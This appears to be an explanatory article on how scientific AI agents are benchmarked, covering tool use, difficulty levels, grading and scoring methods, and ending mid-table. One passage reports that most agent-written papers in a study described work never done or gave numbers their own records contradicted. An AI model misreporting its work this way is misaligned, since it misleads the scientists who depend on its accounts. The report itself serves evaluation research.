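# Benchmarks for Scientific Agents: Difficulty Levels and Comparisons With and Without Tools

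## What is tested when a scientific agent is run with and without tools?

A scientific agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take several steps and call tools to complete a scientific task. The language model reads and writes text, like the one behind a chatbot. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call during a task, such as a Python interpreter, a chemistry database, a physics simulator, or a web search. Researchers measure scientific agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks sort their tasks into difficulty levels, and developers often publish two scores for one model on the same tasks, one with tools available and one without. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 59.0 without tools and 64.5 with them, according to figures that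 R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' own documents. Interpreting that difference requires knowing what happens in each run.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself can only produce text. Given a chemistry question, it can write out reasoning and an answer, but it cannot look up a boiling point, and it can only do calculations in its own writing. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a harness, the program around the model that supplies prompts, offers tools, returns their results and determines when a run ends. The prompt lists each available tool with a description and the inputs it needs.

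The model requests a tool by writing a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments (the input values). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of criteria and metrics, defines a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. The harness, not the model, reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result, such as a number, a table or an error message, to the text the model reads. The model then continues from this longer text with more reasoning, another call or a final answer. Engineers often label the recurring parts Thought, Action and Observation, and call the pattern ReAct.

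The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides a scientific agent into a planner that splits up the problem, a memory, an action space (everything the agent can do) and a verifier that checks intermediate results and sends faulty ones back. One language model often fills several of these roles. The action space can include experiments in a real laboratory. For example, Coscientist, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, has four commands, which let it search the web, run Python, read documentation and carry out an experiment.

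Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, give a worked example of the loop. SciAgentGym is a software environment with 1,780 tools from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The example concerns a ligand, a small molecule that binds to a pocket in a larger one. The agent has to choose among four candidates: anthracene, phenanthrene, acenaphthylene and fluorene. The task also lays down the rule for choosing, which is to work out

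S = 100 × asphericity + 10 × eccentricity

for each molecule and take the lowest. Asphericity and eccentricity are measures of shape, both near 0 for a ball and near 1 for a rod.

The agent first calls a tool that converts chemical names into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters. It passes the result to a second tool, which computes three-dimensional properties, but the call returns an error because a parameter is missing. The agent repeats the call, naming the method for building the three-dimensional shape, and the tool works. After another call to draw a comparison of the candidates, the agent answers acenaphthylene, with S = 25.94 + 8.96 = 34.9. The log contains 12 steps and 20 tool calls for the whole run.

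(The rule is an odd one, incidentally. The stated aim of the task is a rod-shaped ligand, and the lowest S belongs to the least rod-like of the four. An agent that spotted the mismatch and answered anthracene, the longest and thinnest, would presumably lose the mark, because the reference answer follows the rule.)

The same question tests different skills with and without tools, so a model can do well on one version and poorly on the other. Without tools, the model would have to estimate the shapes of four molecules from memory and do the arithmetic itself, and it would never see the error message. With tools, it needs less chemistry and more skill at choosing a function, filling in its inputs and interpreting error messages about them.

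### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs tasks, something to check the results against, a harness to run everything, and a rule for turning the checks into a score. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a trial as one attempt at a task and a grader as the logic that marks that attempt. Because a model's output varies from run to run, careful testers run several trials of each task.

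Benchmarks grade agents' work in different ways. In SciAgentBench, which Shen and colleagues built on SciAgentGym, a program compares the agent's answer with the reference and accepts numbers within a tolerance of 0.05. If the two differ only in wording, a second language model judges whether they mean the same thing. In *BixBench3*, a computational biology benchmark, a program compares whole data files with those from the original published study. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) set the passing similarity score at 0.80 with the help of expert reviewers.

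Details of the grading and the harness can affect a score more than everything else combined. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made them impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point rise came from the fixes and how much from the harness, but the 42% cannot be read as a measurement of the model.

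The most common score is the success rate, the share of tasks solved in full. For N tasks, with Sᵢ equal to 1 if the agent solves task i and 0 if it does not,

success rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

SciAgentBench counts a task as solved only if the agent answers every sub-question correctly, so an agent that gets three out of four right scores zero on that task. The benchmark has 259 tasks made up of 1,134 sub-questions, or a little over four per task on average. If an agent answered each sub-question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about 41% (0.8⁴) of the tasks with four sub-questions. Koch and colleagues give partial credit instead, scoring each task by the share of requested files that pass. An equally good agent would score much higher under that rule, so success rates and partial-credit scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

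The tool gain is the with-tools score minus the without-tools score, in percentage points. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, so its gain is 5.5 percentage points, or about 9% of its score without tools. The gain is negative if a model does worse with tools.

The gain is the difference between the two scores, so it can change when either score does. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 56.8 without tools and 64.7 with them, a gain of 7.9 points. Mythos 5 has a smaller gain, nearly all because it scores 2.2 points higher without tools. The two models score almost the same with tools, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that Mythos 5 uses them less well.

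### Four kinds of scientific test

Question sets are the most familiar kind of benchmark. Each question has a definite answer, and how the agent reaches it usually doesn't affect the score. *LABBench2* (2026), an example from biology, tests practical research skills such as finding literature and troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

A tool-use environment supplies both tools and tasks, and tests whether an agent can find the right tools and chain them together. SciAgentBench and OpenSciToolBench are examples. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026) introduces OpenSciToolBench, arguing that earlier tests tend to have short chains of tool calls and task descriptions that reveal the tool's name.

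In data-analysis and coding workflows, the agent gets files and a computer and must produce the kind of output a working scientist would. In BixBench3, the agent must use prescribed methods to regenerate 138 result files from the raw data of 20 published biology studies. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48 out of 1. *SciWorkBench* (2026) covers workflows in four sciences and reports a mean score of 57.38 for its best agent. It also reports a recurring weakness in turning scientific knowledge into a procedure for the task at hand.

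Open research tasks have no known answer. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Each of nine agents then wrote a paper on every follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. AI systems graded the papers against the scientists' conditions one by one, which is less certain than comparing two numbers.

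How capable an agent looks depends heavily on the kind of test. *SciAgentArena* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) tested 18 agents on about 200 biomedical tasks and found them useful for well-specified data analysis but weak at open-ended discovery.

Whether a run without tools makes sense also depends on the kind of test. A BixBench3 task comes with 67 gigabytes of raw data on average. A model that cannot execute code could not open the files, so its score of zero would be uninformative. A comparison needs tasks that a model can at least attempt in writing. Question sets meet this requirement, and so does SciAgentBench, whose tasks Shen and colleagues adapted from existing collections of science questions.

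### Why designers want levels and two conditions

A single success rate doesn't show where an agent fails. An agent that solves 40% of tasks may fail at random, or it may solve every short task and fail on the long ones, and the two problems would need different remedies. Difficulty levels are meant to distinguish these cases. SciAgentBench, for example, groups its tasks by the number of steps in a solution, so a score that falls from one level to the next suggests that the agent has trouble with solutions that take many steps.

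Difficulty levels also help keep a benchmark useful as models improve. Benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that agents solve nearly every solvable task and even a much better model gains only a point or two. In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 workflows from researchers' own practice, after tuning the tasks to challenge the newest models. The best of these, Claude Opus 5, solved 30%. A later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists GPT-6 Astra, a model from early September, at 68.1%. A task's difficulty is therefore relative to particular models at a particular date. Including harder tasks delays saturation, as does replacing tasks regularly, which the Terminal-Bench team plans to do. *AutoSciBench* (2026) automates this work by letting agents attempt each task and then revising it to close the shortcuts they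 found. The agents' average accuracy on the resulting tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower in computational biology and 25.5 lower in materials science than on tasks written by people.

Scientific agents are tested with and without tools because an agent's score belongs to a whole system. Anthropic describes testing an agent as testing the harness and the model together. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of research tasks, points out that when one agent beats another, it may have the better model or may simply have access to a better source of information. Running the same model without tools gives a baseline for what it can do from its own knowledge and reasoning, and the difference between the two scores is what the rest of the system adds.

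In practice, the two runs tend to differ in more than the tools. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the two set-ups that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview on that exam. The run without tools was reasoning only. The run with tools had web search, page fetching and code execution, plus a procedure for condensing earlier text that let a single attempt run to 3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of the 7.9-point gain could come from being able to work for longer. In SciAgentBench, only the with-tools prompt includes an instruction to write a step-by-step plan before starting. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images as well as text, examines whether tool access produces the higher score, and includes settings that separate the effect of writing a tool call from the effect of the result that comes back.

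The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Shen and colleagues tested about 5,000 candidate tasks on four leading models and discarded those that the models got right more than half the time on average. They did this before putting any task into the tool environment, so the remaining tasks tend to be ones that models fail without tools. This lowers the without-tools score and leaves more room for tools to improve it.

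Difficulty levels also depend on the designer's choices. Suppose the chemistry toolbox contained one large tool that took four names and returned the molecule with the lowest S. The ligand task would shrink from twelve steps to one or two, and a scheme that counts steps would relabel it as easy, even though the chemistry had not changed. The tool gain would probably change as well, because the call that failed for lack of a parameter would no longer exist. Both the level and the tool gain therefore depend on how the designer divided up the tools, worded the prompts and picked the questions, although people quote the level as a fact about the task and the gain as a fact about the model.

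## How are tasks sorted into difficulty levels, and do the levels track real difficulty?

Designers usually work out one solution to each task, check that it runs, and count its steps or the tools it uses. This solution is the task's reference path, and tasks with longer paths go into higher levels. Some designers instead ask experts how hard each task is, or rank whole types of task.

### Counting steps and tools

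*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of the counting method, sorting questions by the number of steps and tools they need. It has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, some of them about science. A level 1 question needs at most one tool and no more than 5 steps. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial, which is on a government website. Level 2 questions take roughly 5 to 10 steps and a combination of tools, and level 3 has no upper limit on either. At the time, GPT-4 with tools solved at most 30% of level 1 questions and none at level 3.

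*GAIA* acknowledges that its levels are loosely defined. Because there is "not a single definition of step or tool", it relies on counts of the steps and tools its own question writers used. It also allows a question with fewer than 10 steps into level 3 if the question needs complicated web navigation. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, gives GAIA boundaries that differ from the published ones, with 1–2 steps for level 1 and 3–5 for level 2.

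SciAgentBench has firmer cut-offs. The table shows its three levels and the models' success rates with tools at each level. The three named models are from 2025 and had the highest overall scores of the 19 that Shen and colleagues tested.

| Level | Steps | Tasks | GPT-5 | Grok 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Mean of 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or fewer | 54 | 58.8% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 47.4% |
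| 2 | 4 to 7 | 126 | 38.4% | 43.9% | 36.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 8 or more | 79 | 34.6% | 28.6% | 20.3% | 16.4% |

OpenSciToolBench has 900 questions in four levels, which differ in length and in the kind of thinking required. *SciToolAgent-Evo* takes the idea for these levels from the Cognitive Rigor Matrix, a grid that education researchers use to classify classroom tasks.

- Level 1 (1–2 tools) names the tool or hints at it clearly.
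- Level 2 (2–4 tools) asks about a property in scientific terms, and the agent has to infer which tools would measure it.
- Level 3 (3–6 tools) gives several candidates, such as molecules, and several conditions that the right one must meet.
- Level 4 (5–10 tools) describes a research goal with competing criteria and leaves the agent to plan the analysis.

The ranges for the number of tools overlap, so a question that needs four tools could belong to level 2 or level 3, depending on the kind of thinking it requires. The designers had GPT-5.1 write the questions from a set of compatible tools and a separate prompt for each level, and reviewers then checked that each question suited its level. A standard ReAct agent running on GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% of the test questions correctly at level 1, 54% at level 2, 26% at level 3 and 20% at level 4.

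### Levels from expert judgement and task type

In *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctorates labelled 784 questions about recent AI research papers as easy, medium or hard according to the depth of reasoning each requires. Answering a question can mean reading a chart, following a citation to another paper or querying a database. The best system, a team of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.8% of all the questions correctly and 18.5% of the 249 hard ones. Its accuracy works out at 63% on the easy questions and 42% on the medium ones.

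*SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 103 tasks into four types, ranked by intended difficulty. From easiest to hardest, an agent has to find an entry in scientific databases, identify a paper from a vague description, fill in missing citations, and build a comparison table from many papers. The last two types carry more weight in the overall score because the designers consider them harder.

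The results follow that order consistently only when models run without search. All seven models without search did better at finding database entries than at identifying papers, as the designers intended, but five of the six systems with search did the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro scored 23% on the database tasks and 13% on the paper tasks without search, and 33% and 53% with it. Both types use the same scoring rule, so a difference in metric can't explain the reversal. Search seems to help more with finding a partly described paper than with following a chain of database records.

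### Why longer tasks score lower

An agent can score lower on long tasks even if their steps are no harder than those in short tasks, because the chances of success multiply across steps, as they do across sub-questions. If the agent gets each step right independently with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, it completes 73% of three-step tasks (0.9³) and 43% of eight-step tasks (0.9⁸).

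GPT-5's success rate on SciAgentBench falls from 58.8% at level 1 to 34.6% at level 3, or to 0.59 of its level 1 value. Five extra steps at 90% reliability each would produce the same fall (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The average for all 19 models falls further, to 0.35 of its level 1 value, which corresponds to 81% reliability per step. These reliability estimates are on the low side because they assume five extra steps, the smallest possible gap between the two levels. If the real gap is larger, a higher reliability would produce the same fall.

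The calculation predicts the drop between levels better than it predicts the scores. At 90% reliability, GPT-5 should solve at least 73% of level 1 tasks, but it solved 59%. Something besides length must be lowering its score, such as misreading a question or a figure. One likely reason is that the designers kept only tasks that leading models mostly failed, so a short task had to be hard in some other way to be included. The drop is also uneven across levels. GPT-5 loses 20 points between levels 1 and 2 and 4 between levels 2 and 3, while Grok 4.1 loses 6 and then 15. With 126 and 79 tasks in the upper two levels, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points.

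Real agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective reliability rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. An agent with p = 0.9 that repairs half of its errors reaches 0.95, and its success rates on three-step and eight-step tasks become 86% and 66%. Shen and colleagues measured how often a model took a correct action immediately after a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 40% of the time at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12, so a single constant p is a simplification.

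Scores by difficulty level can't distinguish an agent that makes occasional slips from one that lacks the knowledge for the harder problems. Checking its work would help the first agent but not the second. To tell them apart, evaluators need either a record of which steps failed or long tasks made by joining short ones that the agent is known to solve.

### What else changes with the level

SciAgentBench's toolbox contains both single-purpose tools and composite tools, which run several operations as one procedure. The length of a reference path therefore depends partly on which kind its author chose. The ligand task, for example, would take only a step or two if one composite tool performed most of the operations. The agent also has a Python interpreter, and a few lines of code can replace several tool calls.

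GPT-5, the best agent, made an average of 3.41 tool calls per task. The reference paths average at least 4.6 steps, based on the fewest steps each task's level allows (1, 4 or 8). GPT-5 was either doing part of the work in its written reasoning, which SciAgentBench also counts as a step, or taking shorter routes. Shen and colleagues accept that a reference path is one valid strategy among several.

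A difficulty level based on the number of tool calls has no clear meaning when a model runs without tools. Looking up an obscure melting point counts as easy because it takes one database call, but a model without the database may have no way to find the number. Eight unit conversions in a row count as a long task, yet a good model can write them out in a few lines. Shen and colleagues give scores by level only for the runs with tools, so their results don't show whether level 3 is also the hardest without them.

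Other features of a task change along with its level. In SciAgentBench, the average prompt is almost twice as long at level 2 as at level 1, but only 7% longer at level 3 than at level 2. GPT-5's scores fall a lot between the first two levels and a little between the last two, which fits the change in prompt length at least as well as the number of steps. The number of sub-questions may also matter, because each one is another chance to fail. The average ranges from 3.7 per task in materials science to 5.0 in chemistry, but Shen and colleagues don't break it down by level. The mix of subjects could matter too. The models average 32% in physics and only 19% in materials science, so a level with a large share of materials tasks would look hard whatever its step count.

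OpenSciToolBench has a similar problem with the format of its questions. At level 1, 253 of the 262 questions are free-response, but at level 2, 144 of the 238 are multiple choice or true/false, which an agent can sometimes get right by guessing. Guessing would raise the level 2 scores, so the real increase in difficulty between those levels is probably larger than it appears from the scores. From level 1 to level 4, the average number of conditions in a question also rises from 0 to 4.8, and the average path grows from 1.6 tools to 5.2. Either change could lower the scores, and the results by level don't separate their effects.

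PaperArena reports enough detail to correct for question format. Open-ended questions, which are difficult for agents, make up 56% of its hard questions and only 14% of its easy ones. If the hard questions had the same mix of formats as the easy ones, the best agent would score about 23% on them instead of 18.5%. Format therefore explains about 5 points of the 44-point gap between easy and hard questions, and at least part of the rest reflects real differences in difficulty that the experts' labels capture.

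### Asking people, timing people

Expert ratings avoid the problem of counting steps. PaperArena's reviewers agreed well, with an agreement score of 0.83 on a random sample of questions. But experts tend to judge how hard a task would be for a person rather than an agent, and labelling hundreds of tasks takes a lot of their time.

Using language models to rate difficulty would be cheaper than using human experts, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of quantum science questions, compares ratings from human experts and a version of GPT-5 on a five-level scale. The experts put most questions at level 2 or 3, while the model's ratings were spread fairly evenly over levels 2 to 4. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares models' ratings with how difficult exam questions were for students. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than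 they matched the students' results, and larger models weren't reliably more accurate. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then test an agent on the same tasks. They fit a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time and report the time at which the curve crosses 50%, called the agent's time horizon. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

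The time people take to solve a task is measured in minutes, and it doesn't change when a designer merges two of the agent's tools into one. It also allows comparisons between benchmarks that share no other measure of difficulty. GAIA's simplest questions took people about 6 minutes and its most complex about 17, so its three levels span less than a threefold range. SciExplore, by contrast, includes only questions that people with a search engine failed to solve within 10 minutes.

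When difficulty is measured by completion time, the result depends heavily on who does the task and with what equipment. A chemist with the right software could compare the shapes of four ligand candidates in minutes, while the same chemist with pencil and paper might need days. Some scientific work is slow for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as waiting for a simulation to finish. A tedious task, such as checking a thousand records, can also take a person hours when a short program would do it in a second.

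Human success rates are easier to collect than times, and for some subjects they already exist in large numbers. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes a dataset whose difficulty ratings come partly from human results in mathematics contests, programming contests and online chess. Scientific agent tasks rarely have such records, so benchmark designers have to recruit people to attempt them. Three doctoral students answered 200 of PaperArena's questions using web search and GPT-4o. Their scores work out to 90% on easy questions, 86% on medium and 76% on hard.

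The three levels are therefore in the same order of difficulty for the students and the best agent, but the students' scores drop 14 points from easy to hard, while the agent's drop 44. The reliability calculation predicts a pattern like this, since someone who rarely makes mistakes loses little on a longer task. Judged by human success rates alone, PaperArena's levels would look quite close in difficulty. GAIA is a more extreme case, with people answering 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answering 15%.

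### Estimating difficulty from results

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and e is the constant 2.718…. If ability and difficulty are equal, P is 50%. The further the ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer P gets to 100%.

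An agent with ability 2 solves a task of difficulty 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and an agent with ability 0 solves it with probability 27%. On an easier task, with difficulty −1, the same agents succeed 95% and 73% of the time. In practice, researchers start with a table of which agents solved which tasks and use a program to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit it.

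Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that the share of models that fail a task is not enough to measure its difficulty, because it also matters how capable those models are. Suppose an agent with ability 2 solves task A in half its attempts, and a much weaker agent, with ability −1, solves task B in half its attempts. Both tasks have a failure rate of 50%, but the formula gives task A a difficulty of 2 and task B a difficulty of −1. It predicts that the weaker agent would solve task A only 5% of the time.

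The correction matters most when different agents have attempted different tasks, as often happens on public leaderboards. If every agent attempts every task equally often, the simple formula ranks the tasks in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between them. Consistent with this, *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, found that failure rates and item response theory, fitted to 35 models' answers, agreed about equally well with human ratings of difficulty.

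Wang and colleagues used a version with one more number for each task, its discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A task with high discrimination separates strong agents from weak ones sharply. When discrimination (a) is 2, an agent whose ability is 1 above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 73% when a = 1. On a task with low discrimination, success depends less on ability, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. Estimating discrimination for each task can change the order of the tasks, but it needs more data, and Wang and colleagues had only nine models, in two set-ups each, to estimate it for 784 questions.

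A good estimate of difficulty requires results from agents with a wide range of ability. Sun and colleagues ran 12 models of very different sizes up to 32 times on each question. For agent benchmarks, where running that many trials is expensive, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. If no agent has solved a task, the results set only a lower limit on its difficulty. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which applies the method to four coding benchmarks, leaves such tasks out when comparing the benchmarks.

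That study also estimates separate abilities for the model and the harness, which suits agents better than a single number. The two are hard to separate when a harness appears with only one model. If that model is strong, the harness tends to get a high ability estimate, presumably because it receives some of the credit for the model. Similarly, a difficulty based on runs with tools describes the task for agents with those tools, and SciExplore's reversal suggests that it may not hold without them.

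Measured difficulties can also show how much a benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of tasks. SciAgentBench has more tasks at level 2 than at either other level, and Grok 4.1 leads GPT-5 by more than 5 points on those tasks. GPT-5 leads by 1 point overall, but its lead would be about 3 points if all three levels counted equally.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much such a mix can distort a comparison. They put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average, a benchmark's tasks would have to move along it to match the tester's desired mix. The error in one model's lead over another is at most this distance multiplied by the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. For example, if the distance is 0.10 and the lead changes by at most 40 points per unit of difficulty, the measured lead is off by at most 4 points. With an even spread of difficulty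 as the target, 10 of 25 popular benchmarks had a distance of 0.10 or more.

The study also looks at gaps, which are stretches of the difficulty scale that contain no tasks. A model can improve greatly within a gap without any change in its score, and running the benchmark more times won't reveal the improvement. A benchmark with three levels may still have large gaps, because the levels don't show how the difficulty of tasks is spread within them.

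### How well designers' labels match measured difficulty

The largest comparison is in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which covers ordinary question sets without tools. The paper uses the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets to estimate the difficulty of every question. It then compares these estimates with human-based measures such as school grade, expert rating, question length and number of reasoning steps. The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

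Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps, the measure closest to the step counts in agent benchmarks, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but almost no correlation on MATH, a set of competition problems (−0.08). Answer length did best on MATH, at 0.56, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, longer answers were weakly associated with easier questions (−0.28).

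Poor difficulty estimates don't seem to explain the low figures. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups by estimated difficulty and tested newer models that had not been used to make the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. Tasks that are hard for one language model are apparently hard for others too, even when human measures of difficulty fail to predict it.

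Two other studies of mathematics find somewhat better agreement. *RIDE* reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between measured difficulty and human ratings. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the typical measured difficulty of MATH-500 problems generally rises with their human labels, which run from 1 to 5. Exceptions include level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra, and measured difficulty varies more within the higher levels.

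These results are compatible. A label can be right on average for a hundred problems but poorly predict how hard any one of them is, because the levels overlap so much. The average score at each level is therefore meaningful, but an agent that is said to "do level 3 tasks" may have solved only the third of them that were easy for it.

PaperArena provides a similar comparison for agents with tools. Wang and colleagues found that the measured difficulties of its easy, medium and hard questions formed three well-separated peaks in the expected order, which is better agreement than in most of Kordi and colleagues' datasets. It may have helped that experts labelled each question after working out its solution and the tools it needed. Some questions were still much harder for the agents than their labels implied, especially among those labelled medium.

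SciExplore tests more directly whether step counts track difficulty. Its database tasks need between 2 and 6 hops, where a hop is a move from one record to a related one. Human accuracy falls with every added hop, from 67% to 60%, 50%, 38% and 25%. Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent that did best on these tasks, scored 44%, 50%, 25%, 63% and 25% at the same hop counts. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of hops doesn't track difficulty for agents. They explain that people narrow a search record by record, while an agent often guesses the final answer from memory and then searches for evidence to confirm it. An agent that guesses well can skip most of the hops.

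The explanation is plausible, but it rests on little data. The percentages imply that the five groups contain only 9, 10, 8, 8 and 4 tasks, so a single task moves a score by 10 to 25 points. Gemini 3 Pro with search scored 44%, 40%, 13%, 25% and 25% on the same groups, which looks more like a decline. We would need many more tasks at each number of hops to tell whether the length of the chain affects agents' scores.

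## How does taking away help make the same task harder?

Tasks with different step counts may also differ in wording, subject and format. Designers can avoid many of these differences by keeping the question the same and changing how much help comes with it. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, did this as early as 2024. At its easiest level, the agent received the output of the original code and only had to answer questions about it. At its hardest, the agent had to install the software and run the code itself.

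### One figure, three amounts of help

*LABBench2*, which has about 1,900 biology tasks, varies the help with figures and tables from research papers. Specialists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables. They had to make sure that the answer appeared only in the figure or table and not in the paper's main text. Each question comes in three modes:

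- In image mode, the model receives a picture of the figure or table.
- In paper mode, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right figure or table.
- In retrieval mode, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

According to the *LABBench2* announcement, the modes are meant to show how much retrieval problems limit a model. LAB-Bench, the 2024 predecessor, always supplied the image and a list of possible answers. Models score 26 to 46 points lower on the new benchmark, but most of its questions are also new, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing help alone.

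The table gives the best score in each mode on the *LABBench2* leaderboard. The leaderboard dates from March 2026, according to the *Benchmarks* page of Edison Scientific, the company behind the test.

| Questions | Image | Paper | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures (GPT-5.2 in every mode) | 66.3% | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Tables (a different model in each mode) | 95.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

### Finding the stage where answers are lost

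Scores by mode can be turned into a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds at each stage of the work. Suppose a model scores 90% with the image, 75% with the paper and 40% with only the question. With the image, it only has to read the figure, so it reads figures correctly 90% of the time. With the paper, it also has to locate the figure, and 75 / 90 = 0.83 estimates how often it manages that. In the same way, 40 / 75 = 0.53 estimates how often it finds the paper. Multiplying the three stages gives back the retrieval score:

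0.90 × 0.83 × 0.53 ≈ 0.40.

By these estimates, improving search would help most. Perfect search would raise the model's retrieval score from 40% to 75%. Perfectly locating figures inside papers would raise it only to 48% (0.90 × 0.53), and perfect reading to 44% (0.83 × 0.53).

GPT-5.2's real scores on figures correspond to 67, 65 and 43 correct answers out of 101, which gives estimates of 0.66 for reading the figure, 0.97 for locating it and 0.66 for finding the paper. Reading the figure and finding the paper therefore lower this model's score by about the same proportion, while locating the figure barely lowers it. *LABBench2* attributes the largest drops both to finding the source and to locating the right part of it, but only the drop from finding the source is clear in GPT-5.2's scores on figures.

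The two-question gap between image and paper mode could easily be due to chance. A public catalogue of AI tests reports a rerun of GPT-5.2 on the *LABBench2* image questions without tools. The model scored 52.5% in the rerun and 56.4% in the original run, a larger difference than the one between the two modes. The 66.3% on the leaderboard presumably comes from a run with tools.

The calculation assumes that the tasks in each mode match, and that a model can succeed in a harder mode only if it could also succeed in the easier one. The second assumption can fail on real tasks. A model may remember a result without finding the paper, which makes its search look better than it is. A paper's methods section may also make a figure easier to understand. In that case, 0.97 would overstate how often GPT-5.2 locates the right figure, because the extra context would offset some of the failures to find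 it.

Each ratio also applies only to the questions that the model could answer with more help. In the invented example, 0.53 is the share of papers the model finds among those whose figures it can locate and read. If clear figures tend to appear in well-known papers, which are easier to find, the model would find a typical paper less than 53% of the time.

### DNA sequences in a prompt, a file or a database

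LABBench2 also varies how much help models get in its DNA-sequence tasks. Its 400 sequence questions come from 20 templates with 20 variants each. One template asks for primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to be copied. The sequence can be in the prompt or in an attached file, or the model may have to retrieve it. Many primers can be correct, so a program checks the answer by simulating the copying reaction.

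Models do slightly better when the sequence is in the prompt than when it is in a file, and very poorly when they have to retrieve it, even with tools. GPT-5.2 without tools scored 9.5% in retrieval mode in the original test and 11.5% in the *LABBench2* rerun. Without tools, a model can't look anything up, so it has to answer from memory or guess.

Giving a model tools can also make the harder input mode the easier one. LABBench2 has 14 cloning tasks, in which the model plans how to assemble a piece of DNA from start to finish. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 did better when the sequences were in a file than when they were in the prompt. The sequences often run to 3,000 letters or more. The model's code can read them directly from a file, but if they are in the prompt, the model probably has to copy them into its code and may make mistakes. This is weak evidence, because each task is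 worth about 7 percentage points.

### Taking away the instructions

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes instructions instead of source material. It has 60 research projects in 11 fields, and each project comes in four versions with the same goal, data and scoring. In one project, the agent receives measurements of a pattern that changes over time on a flat surface and has to predict its later state.

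- **B1** gives the equation that governs the pattern, a way to represent the pattern as a sum of waves, and the formulas for advancing it through time.
- **B2** describes the kind of equation involved and names several suitable families of methods, but leaves the agent to build the solver.
- **B3** gives only the goal, the data and the required outputs.
- **B4** adds distractions to B3, such as unhelpful guesses about the equation and chatter about sport and upcoming meetings.

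The next table shows the average score out of 100 across 18 combinations of model and harness, along with the individual scores for four of them. The tests date from August 2026, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra or later models. "Ultra" and "xhigh" are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 | 50.41 |
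| Claude Opus 5 | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 | 42.39 |
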